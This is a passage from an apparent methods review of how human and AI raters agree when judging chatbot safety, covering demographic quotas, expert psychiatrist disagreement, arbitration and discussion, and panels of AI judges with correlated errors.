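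At 1.7%, a proportional quota has very little effect. On an item that splits the pool 60/40, it raises the match rate of a team of nine by about 0.2 points, while going from seven raters to nine adds 2.3 points. Quotas on several traits at once could remove more variation, and a few conversations have much wider gaps than the average.

Small differences between groups matter more when a whole team comes from one group. Suppose the pool consists of two equal groups and is evenly divided on an item. If group membership explains 1.7% of the variance in ratings, the groups differ by about 13 points, with 56.5% of one and 43.5% of the other rating the item "unsafe". Teams of nine from the two groups would then vote "unsafe" 66% and 34% of the time, and teams of 101 would do so 91% and 9% of the time. Larger single-group teams contradict each other more consistently because averaging more ratings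 within each group doesn't remove the difference between the groups.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they asked language models to predict the ratings. Giving the models details about each rater's background barely improved their predictions of single votes but did improve those of the crowd's overall opinion.

Several studies separate the effect of a group from the effect of its individual members, so that a few strict people don't make the whole group look strict.

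In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) modeled harmful-language ratings with a separate baseline for each rater. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of one of these datasets, POPQUORN, had reported such effects but did not account for differences between individual raters. Some combinations of rater and text still mattered. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The method shrinks weak effects toward zero, so it can miss small group differences.

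In a similar analysis by Homan and colleagues, a model with a term for each rater and each conversation explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%. These added factors explain 28% of the variation when the rater and conversation terms are left out of the total. That figure includes the round of data collection, which had the largest effect, so it isn't the share due to demographics alone.

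In one model, South Asian women were stricter than White raters, while East Asian women were more lenient. An evaluator filling an "Asian" quota could therefore move the majority vote in either direction, depending on which group the raters came from.

A demographic trait can have a large effect on individual judgments and still explain little of the overall variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black rater called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater, yet demographics and unexplained error together made up only 8% of the variation. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises a 50% chance to 85% but a 1% chance to only 5%, so it rarely changes the label on a clear-cut tweet. The 8% is a share of all variation, including the differences between tweets, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7% for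 DICES.

### Adding raters only where they matter

In *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) propose using a small pilot to find out which groups matter for which content. They simulated the method on DICES-350.

1. Choose 50 conversations at random as a pilot and use the ratings of all 120 raters.
2. For each type of harm, find the demographic group that says "unsafe" most often.
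3. Give each of the other 300 conversations five raters, at least three of them from the group that was strictest on that type of harm.
4. Flag a conversation if any of the five calls it unsafe.

The method was meant to flag every conversation that at least 10% of the full pool called unsafe. Across 1,000 runs, it found 83.0% of these conversations, compared with 79.5% for five random raters. The share of flags that were correct was nearly the same (96.3% and 96.5%, respectively). The pilot and the main round needed 7,500 ratings, about 18% of the 42,000 in the full table.

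The second result comes from a weak test, because the 10% rule classifies 92% of the conversations as unsafe. An evaluator who flagged every conversation would catch all the unsafe ones and be right 92% of the time. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance.

Diversity-aware teams also gain about as much as a sixth random rater would add. Five random raters left 23.9% of conversations unflagged, and the diversity-aware teams left 20.5%. The beta model used earlier for DICES-350 gives 24% for five random raters and 20% for six. Adding a sixth rater for 300 conversations would take 300 ratings, while the pilot used 6,000. The pilot would therefore save ratings overall only after about 6,000 conversations, although a smaller pilot might work too.

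A large developer may well rate that many conversations, and the pilot also shows which groups see which harms. But the method suits a rule in which one vote is enough to flag a conversation. With a majority vote, reserving three of five seats for one group lets that group decide the label. In the opening example, a team of three people from A and two from B votes "unsafe" 72% of the time, compared with 59% for a team of five people chosen at random.

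### Whether to reduce the votes to one label

A developer eventually has to decide whether a reply is acceptable, and a majority vote by a team that mirrors the users gives each person's opinion the same weight. Davani and colleagues decline to treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's. They add that moderation rules need not differ for a group just because it finds more content offensive. If no group has special authority, counting people equally is a reasonable default.

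Under majority voting, small groups rarely change the outcome. If a group that makes up 12% of the population unanimously calls a reply unsafe, the majority label is still "safe" unless at least 43% of everyone else agrees.

Majority voting can erase a minority's input completely, whereas averaging only weakens it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that losing this input can make the label less accurate as well as less fair. They call the problem perspectival homogenization, meaning that some step in building an AI system removes relevant disagreement without good reason.

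Fazelpour and Fleisher base part of their argument on standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy. It holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that marginalized people who have worked together to understand their situation may recognize harms that others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher give hate speech as an example. They also argue that disagreement is itself evidence, because someone who sees only the final label can't tell how much confidence it deserves.

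Evidence is mixed on whether crowds notice harms that trained raters miss. In DICES-350, the experts were much stricter than the crowd, even about bias. In DIVE, the policy-trained raters passed many biased images that the diverse crowd found harmful. But Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

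Publishing the full distribution of votes avoids the information loss that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe, but it doesn't show who dissented. A 70/30 split might mean that every group is divided 70/30, or that one group making up 30% of the pool disagrees unanimously with everyone else. The second case is more likely to point to a harm that the majority doesn't see, and only a breakdown by group would distinguish it from the first.

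Group-level votes need many more raters, though. Nine raters from each of five groups makes 45 per item. With smaller teams, an evaluator who acts whenever any group votes "unsafe" will raise many false alarms. If all five groups are split 60/40 in favor of "safe" and each supplies five raters, at least one group will vote "unsafe" 85% of the time. With an 80/20 split, this still happens 26% of the time. The rule is workable only if each group supplies many raters or the evaluator requires a clear margin.

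Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to count. Davani and colleagues warn that efforts to diversify rater pools can reduce people's differences to demographics. Demographics explain little of the variation in ratings, and the patterns change from one dataset to the next, which supports this warning. Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure, and Rastogi and colleagues defend demographics as a crucial proxy for viewpoints. The DIVE results support that defense for some groups and some kinds of content, but the gaps between individual raters are small.

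Fazelpour and Fleisher share some of these doubts. In standpoint theory, belonging to a group does not automatically give someone the relevant knowledge, and outsiders can acquire it. They also expect diversity to help most on tasks that are complex, uncertain or require local knowledge. Some of the benefits they describe come from discussion, where people have to give reasons and examine each other's evidence. Raters who vote alone, as in DICES and DIVE, don't get those benefits however diverse the team is.

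For most items, demographic quotas mainly protect against a lopsided team. They are a poor substitute for relevant knowledge. An evaluator testing replies about lynching or caste would do better to recruit people who know the subject, and to publish their votes separately so that a larger group can't outvote them.

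## Small expert teams in current safety evaluations

Some safety questions need expert raters. A clinician may notice that a chatbot missed signs of suicidal thinking, and someone who works on mobile apps can tell whether an AI agent is about to approve a payment without permission. Experts are expensive, so evaluators often assign only two or three to each item and ask another to settle disagreements.

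Even among experts, agreement is often modest. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If the experts rated half of the replies undesirable, that corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

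*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement among three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practicing on other examples. Each then rated all 360 replies separately, without knowing which model had written them.

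Each psychiatrist scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, which gave 8,640 ratings. The table shows the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist and for the average of three, followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
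| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

All the single-rater correlations are below 0.40, the usual cutoff for poor reliability. Averaging three psychiatrists' scores raises the correlation above 0.40 for six factors, but not for likelihood of harm or boundaries. Any two psychiatrists gave a reply exactly the same score only about a third of the time.

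Some of the correlations may be low because the replies were similar in quality. The psychiatrists' average scores on the two harm factors were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, which leaves little room for replies to differ.

The psychiatrists disagreed widely about boundaries, however. This factor covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while psychiatrist A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. If a score of 3 counted as a pass, A would pass every reply and C would fail at least 332 of them (92%), so psychiatrist B would decide the majority vote on those replies.

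Steady differences in strictness can also make alpha negative. Two scores for the same reply always come from different psychiatrists, but two scores drawn at random from the whole table sometimes come from the same one. If each of three raters gave every reply their own fixed score, alpha would be about −0.5. A negative alpha therefore doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

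Jafari and colleagues also emphasize that disagreement was high on suicide and self-harm. On replies about suicidal thoughts, scores were on average 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.46 points on replies about ADHD, a gap of 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). But this compares one of the topics with the most disagreement, out of ten, with the topic that had the least, and only 36 replies were about ADHD, so it probably overstates how much disagreement depends on the topic. Disagreement was as high on hallucinations as on suicide.

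### Clinical frameworks or an unclear scale

Each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes after finishing the ratings. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone and generally accepted replies that did no active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know.

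These approaches led A and C to different standards for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks and that a better rating scale would not remove it.

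C's explanation fits the long run of 2s well, but the scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where needed, a recommendation to see a professional. No score fits a reply that has no disclaimer but avoids diagnosis and recommends professional help. C may have focused on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation.

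The evidence for frameworks is weaker on the harm factors. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, and on the published scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues say that C rated the replies as the most harmful, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. They are right only if C used the scale in reverse, because otherwise C saw the least harm.

The interviews also can't separate a clinical framework from one person's habits, because only one psychiatrist represents each framework. None of them rated any reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. Psychiatrist B attributed some disagreement to raters having to guess who is receiving the reply: "I might imagine a different person than you do." More information about the user might reduce this disagreement without changing anyone's clinical views.

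### Why 25 psychiatrists would not settle the question

With a single-rater reliability of 0.087, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that about 25 raters are needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.7. The ends of the published confidence interval for the single-rater figure (0.051 to 0.123) give a range of 17 to 44 raters. These estimates assume that further psychiatrists would differ in the same way as the first three, but three people reveal little about how common each standard is. A second team might have had no one like C, or two such people.

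Even if 25 were the right number, the average would be repeatable but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. It would mainly reflect how many psychiatrists of each kind were on the team. A score halfway between A's and C's is also hard for a developer to use, because neither A nor C thinks it is right.

A majority vote has a different problem, which is that most of a team may hold a view that only a minority of experts share. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists accept a reply without an explicit reminder and 40% do not. In a random team of three, those who insist on the reminder would be in the majority 35% of the time. Since each psychiatrist applies the same standard throughout, that team would fail nearly every reply without a reminder, while another team would pass most of them. In a random team of 25, those who insist on the reminder would still be in the majority 15% of the time.

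The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. In the same article, Jafari says that the number of experts makes no difference when they disagree. That goes a little too far, because a large poll can measure the split, and an evaluator who sees a near-even result knows that the majority label is arbitrary. But polling more experts can't settle whether a chatbot has to remind people that it is an AI. The developer has to choose a rule or report the results both with and without that requirement.

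### Expert teams that agreed more

Clinicians can agree much better than this, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users on five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Alpha was 0.77. Of the 450 sets of three ratings, 336 were unanimous, 113 split 2–1 and one split three ways.

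Each team had one psychologist and two counselors or therapists. The other two members outvoted the psychologist in only seven of the 113 split votes. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, that number would have been about 38. The majority rating matched the psychologist's on 98% of judgments, so adding the other two votes rarely changed the result.

Agreement was similar in a study of AI agents that operate smartphones. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts in running internet products labeled an agent's next action at a risky moment, such as a screen asking for payment, as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions, with a kappa of 0.78, and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. With only 40 borderline actions, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, so borderline cases may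 still be noticeably harder to judge.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested very detailed definitions of three kinds of harm on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The definition of harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines. Annotators at the technology company Cisco judged whether 392 conversations showed an intent to cause or obtain each kind of harm. Three annotators were not unanimous on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for nonviolent crime. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so "no" is presumably the right answer for most conversations, which makes agreement on hate speech easier.

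In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to 200 medical questions were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average (kappa 0.61). Agreement between each physician and the majority of the other nine was higher, at 88.3% (kappa 0.71). These figures imply that a random team of three such physicians would match the majority of a much larger panel on about 91% or 92% of answers.

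The next table puts these results side by side. The pairwise figures for the suicide-risk and HarmBench studies are calculated from the splits above.

| Study | Judgment | Average pairwise agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Mental-health replies, eight five-point scales | 34% | alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Suicide-risk conversations, four categories | 83% | alpha 0.77 |
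| Tang and colleagues | Phone agents' actions, three labels | 86% | kappa 0.78 |
| Berlin and Swanda | Harmful intent, yes or no | 80% to 98% | – |
| Philipp and colleagues | Medical answers, correct or incorrect | 84% | kappa 0.61 |

The table can't show which method makes experts agree, because the people, tasks and rating forms all differ. Even the two mental-health studies share little beyond their subject. Bentley's clinicians read whole conversations, filled in a form with 30 specific questions and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Any of these differences could explain the higher agreement. Giving the same psychiatrists both forms for the same replies would help show how much the form matters.

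The German study allows a better comparison because the same ten physicians also rated how difficult each question was. Alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty, compared with 0.60 for correctness. The physicians judged correctness using a reference answer and written criteria, but rated difficulty by personal impression. A team can therefore be reliable on one type of rating and unreliable on another, even when its members and the material stay the same.

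Most of these results also describe agreement between individual experts, not between the final labels of two teams.

### Clearer definitions

A definition can settle in advance how to rate a point that divides the experts. The psychiatrists were split over reminding users that a chatbot is an AI. On the form used by Bentley and colleagues, a chatbot that never gives this reminder gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A clinician who considers the reminder essential can still apply that rule.

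A more detailed definition doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which the annotators' majority vote differed from that of three language models. Some annotators had put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, but hadn't also marked it as nonviolent crime. Others had flagged violent language that lacked the identifiable target the definition required. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep such long rules in mind. But all the annotators used the long definitions, so the study can't show whether shorter ones would have changed how often they agreed.

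The choice of definition can change more labels than the choice of annotator. Two annotators using the same definition of nonviolent crime disagreed on about 20% of the HarmBench conversations. When GPT-5.4 labeled the same conversations under six different definitions, its labels differed on 21% to 59% of them, depending on which two definitions were compared. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues rescored 200 stored actions by one phone agent under a different rule for what it could do without asking, the share rated safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%.

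### A third opinion

Asking a third expert only when the first two disagree gives the same label as asking all three, provided there are only two possible labels and the third expert votes without seeing the other votes. The label is therefore no more reliable than that of a team of three, but it costs less. When the first two experts agree on 84% of items, the method needs an average of 2.16 votes per item instead of three.

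Philipp and colleagues used this method for another 3,600 questions, each with five AI answers. Two physicians judged each answer and could abstain, which left 2,770 of the 18,000 answers without a majority. One other physician cast the deciding vote on 2,537 of these, so that person's standards determined 14% of the labels. Dividing the disputed answers among several people would reduce the influence of any one of them.

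The third physician judged all five answers to a question, even when only one was in dispute. These extra votes created 120 new ties on answers whose labels had rested on a single vote because one of the original physicians had abstained.

In arbitration, the third person also sees the first two people's reasons. Google DeepMind used this approach in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study in which people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations, then gave and explained a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

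Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. The explanations also showed that some rules were unclear. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and whether the chatbot was at fault if the user had tricked it. An evaluator could settle such questions in the written policy, which would help with every later conversation of the same kind.

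Arbitration leaves some disagreements about the final label unresolved. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are opposite answers to the yes-or-no question, but they are only one point apart, so they don't trigger arbitration. Alpha among the annotators was 0.50, or 0.47 after reducing the scale to yes or no. These figures don't show whether arbitration made the final labels more reliable. Researchers could test this by giving the same disputed conversations to two arbitrators and counting how often they agree.

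### Discussion until the experts agree

Discussion lets experts correct one another before they settle on a label. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared discussion with a majority vote in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. Three people judged whether three AI coding agents had met 365 requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution in the right folder, across 55 software tasks. They first judged the work separately, with minimal instructions, and then discussed their assessments until they agreed. The table shows how often their original judgments matched that consensus.

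| Coding agent | Individual raters | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 83% to 93% | 95.1% |
| GPT-Pilot | 76% to 91% | 94.0% |
| OpenHands | 78% to 90% | 94.3% |

The majority vote corrected most individual mistakes but still differed from the consensus on 5% to 6% of requirements, or about 60 judgments across the three agents. The separate ratings took 58 hours of work. The discussion took another 28.5 hours, or almost half an hour for each majority label it changed. Those discussion hours would have been enough for about one and a half more people to judge everything.

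The consensus is not an independent check on the vote, because the same three people produced both. If all three had missed the same bug, they would probably have had no reason to discuss it. An outvoted member also had to persuade the other two, so the consensus may be closer to the majority vote than a new team's would have been. Zhuge and colleagues accept that some errors probably remain.

Discussion suits this task because evidence can often settle the question. For example, someone who overlooked a file can open it and change their mind. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help their psychiatrists, who disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do. They warn that longer discussion might make experts conform, and that forcing a ruling would require one of them to abandon a defensible clinical view.

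Some of the psychiatrists' disagreements could have come from overlooked details or different guesses about the user, and discussion might resolve those. For the rest, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their framework before rating and keeping the ratings from different frameworks separate. An evaluator could then publish two pass rates for boundaries, one under the framework that requires an explicit reminder and one under the framework that accepts a recommendation to seek professional help.

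## Panels of AI judges

Hiring people to rate chatbot replies is slow and expensive, and a developer may need new ratings every time a model changes. Evaluators therefore increasingly use language models as raters, known as AI judges. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that has to choose the safest of several chatbots. There may be no labeled safety benchmark in Norwegian, building one may cost too much, and data rules may prevent the agency from using an outside company's model. A judge that runs on the agency's own computers can grade every candidate and regrade them after each update.

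Since a model's vote costs very little, evaluators can collect many votes per item. They can ask one model the same question repeatedly, which evens out the randomness in its answers. Or they can ask several different models once each, hoping that some will be right where others are wrong.

### One model asked many times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often this happens when two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, act as judges. Each judge compared two answers to each of 29 questions, on subjects such as coding, writing and ethics, and repeated every comparison 50 times. It could pick either answer or declare a tie. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question.

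Yagubyan then drew K of the 50 verdicts at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many verdicts were needed for higher match rates.

| Questions | 90% match | 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | about 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable questions | 15 | more than 50 |

(The study's abstract gives 15 as the number for a 95% match on unstable questions, but the detailed results show that 15 verdicts reach only 90%.)

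It takes 11 verdicts for the majority vote to match 95% of the time because the inconsistency is concentrated in a few questions. If every question had the average inconsistency rate of 13.6%, three verdicts would be enough. The rate is 2.9% on the stable questions and 23.6% on the unstable ones, with some of those close to 50%. Human teams have the same problem with items that split the pool of raters almost evenly.

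All these figures measure how consistent a judge is with itself. The majority of 50 verdicts is the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong or different from what most people would say. For example, GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have preferred its own style. Asking it another 50 times would not remove either bias.

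A judge's majority verdict also depends on the model and the instructions. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in five of 20 tests. Each majority in those tests came from only 20 verdicts, so chance may explain some of the changes.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero cut the share of inconsistent verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. This makes a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. It can also hide close calls, because a judge that would otherwise choose an answer 55% of the time may choose it every time.

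This experiment is like asking one person the same question on 11 different days, so it can't show how many different people a team needs. The answers were also very similar in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so verdicts on less evenly matched answers would probably change less often.

### Repeated safety audits

Gautam and colleagues repeated entire safety tests instead of individual verdicts. In each test, one model played the user and tried to provoke the chatbot, and a judge graded the conversation on a five-point severity scale. They averaged the results over eight Norwegian scenarios to get a score from 0 to 100.

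For chatbots with their safety training intact, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs settle the score to within about one point, but the two averages have nine runs in common. Leaving out one run shifts the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9, so any ten numbers with that spread would give the same result.

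With this much variation between runs, the average of a new set of ten runs would typically differ from the first average by about four points. The method is meant to detect differences of 5 to 20 points between chatbots, so a five-point gap could easily be noise, while a 20-point gap would be convincing.

Some judges also miss serious failures consistently. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded as severe. Two larger models that can still run locally did this about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 contradicted its own severe grades 4% of the time. These rates treat GPT-5's grades as correct, so the true miss rates could be higher or lower. If the smallest judge regularly overlooks a kind of harm, having it grade the same conversation again will not reveal that harm.

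### Different models that make the same mistakes

Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven companies were worth only about two votes. On two of the study's three benchmarks, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, it picks the more likely explanation of an event. Kohli used 1,000 items from each benchmark and treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct.

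| | First sentence benchmark | Second sentence benchmark | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Panel if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair, since an evaluator needs human labels to identify that judge. Still, the panel fell well short of what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would achieve. On the first benchmark, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, because weighting can't correct a mistake that nearly all the judges make.

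All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first benchmark, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous votes would have been wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Evaluators can therefore have people check items with split votes first, but should also have them check a sample of the unanimous ones.

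Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of company mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 effective votes, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Some judges used different prompts with related models, which may explain why the gap was larger. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes.

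### Why 32 judges can be worth two people or six

Li and colleagues tested 32 newer models on the same three benchmarks and found that the panel's value differed on each. They also tested a panel of 32 on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, which is the only one of the four tasks that resembles a safety rating.

| Task | Effective votes, from errors | Equivalent people, from vote shares | Equivalent people, from variety of errors |
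|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence benchmark | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| Second sentence benchmark | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| Explanations | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

By the first measure, the one Kohli used, 32 newer judges were worth slightly less than nine older ones on all three shared benchmarks, because the newer judges' errors were more strongly correlated.

The second measure compares the panel's vote shares with those of the whole human pool, then finds how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average. Suppose 60% of people and all 32 judges call a reply unsafe. The squared distance between the two sets of shares is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. For n random people, the expected squared distance is (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) / n, or 0.48 / n. The two distances are equal when n = 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5, so the panel is worth 1.5 people, even though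 every judge chose the majority label. This matters to an evaluator who wants to publish the full range of opinion, but one who needs only the majority label loses nothing on that item.

The third measure is the number of randomly chosen people whose differences from the human vote shares would be as varied as the judges'. It gives the highest numbers because it doesn't account for the size of the judges' errors or whether those errors cancel out, so judges who are badly wrong in different ways can still score well.

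The toxicity panel did worst on all three measures. The task itself may not be the reason, because the panel's members were not exactly the same as on the other tasks and people disagreed about many of the comments. Even the majority vote of the five most accurate judges matched the human majority on only 68.5% of the comments. None of these results shows how a panel would do on safety ratings of chatbot conversations such as those in DICES-350.

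Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help. Li and colleagues estimate that going from 32 to 64 judges would raise the second measure by 0.04 to 0.12 people on the three language benchmarks.

### Swapping out redundant judges

Making a panel more varied helped more than enlarging it. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models for each task, then searched for better panels by replacing one or two members. The panels they selected for variety scored 25% to 56% higher for variety and were also 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. By the second measure, they were worth 11% to 33% more people. On toxic comments, for example, the five-judge panel went from being worth 1.18 people to 1.52.

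The removed models ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes from the other judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Their majority is right 80% of the time. If two judges who are each right 70% of the time replace two of them, and all three make mistakes independently, the majority is right 82.6% of the time.

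The search tested thousands of possible panels on the same items used to choose among them. An accuracy gain of 0.1 points is one item out of 1,000, so the smaller gains could disappear on new data. The gains in variety are much larger and more likely to hold up.

### The same measure applied to people

Under this formula, nine people would also count as fewer than nine effective votes. Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels at random for each item and got 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. For nine people, this would be 3.9 to 5.5, roughly twice as many as for nine AI judges. The people lose effective votes only because some items are harder for everyone.

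The figure of two effective votes therefore doesn't apply to a human team drawn at random from a large pool. As such a team grows, its vote converges on the pool majority. The vote of a panel of AI judges may not, because the available models are not a random sample of human opinion.

Human raters can also make the same mistakes, for example if they share a trainer. An evaluator with gold labels for a pilot set could try the swapping method, choosing raters whose mistakes differ rather than those with the highest individual scores. Neither study tested this with people, and the raters would need to label many of the same items. With 100 items, the correlation between two raters' errors has a standard error of about 0.1, which is large enough to hide most useful differences.

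### Replacing one person with a model

Many evaluators want to replace some, but not all, of their human raters. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues introduced AltRA-Test, a method for checking whether a model can take one person's place on a team.

1. Draw a sample of items with replacement.
2. For each item, draw three human ratings without replacement.
3. Make a copy of this human team and replace one randomly chosen rating per item with the model's.
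4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human team and for the mixed team.
5. Set the largest acceptable drop in alpha at a tenth of the human disagreement, which is one minus the human team's alpha.
6. Repeat 300 times. The model passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In DICES-350, the human alpha is 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.80 and the acceptable drop is 0.08. A mixed team needs an alpha above 0.12, with enough margin to rule out chance. The acceptable drop is larger when people disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is 0.20 or above.

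Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 of these (35%) with the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat optimistic, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. With a majority vote over three prompts for every combination, models passed in 83.

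Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every model tested passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate speech dataset. The test worked well on one image dataset with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Mixed teams on DICES-350

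With the best prompt for each model, four of the 11 models passed on DICES-350 in teams of three. They were Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Omar and colleagues also ran the test with teams of five, seven and ten. Seven models passed in teams of ten, but the three additional models passed only narrowly.

This doesn't mean models rate better in larger teams. Replacing one member affects two of the three pairs in a team of three, but only nine of the 45 pairs in a team of ten. Omar and colleagues reduce the acceptable drop in proportion, from 0.08 to 0.024. In the larger team, the model is also compared with nine people on each item instead of two, which makes the estimate less noisy and probably helped the borderline models. The test measures agreement, so it can't show whether a team of ten produces more repeatable majority labels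 than a team of three.

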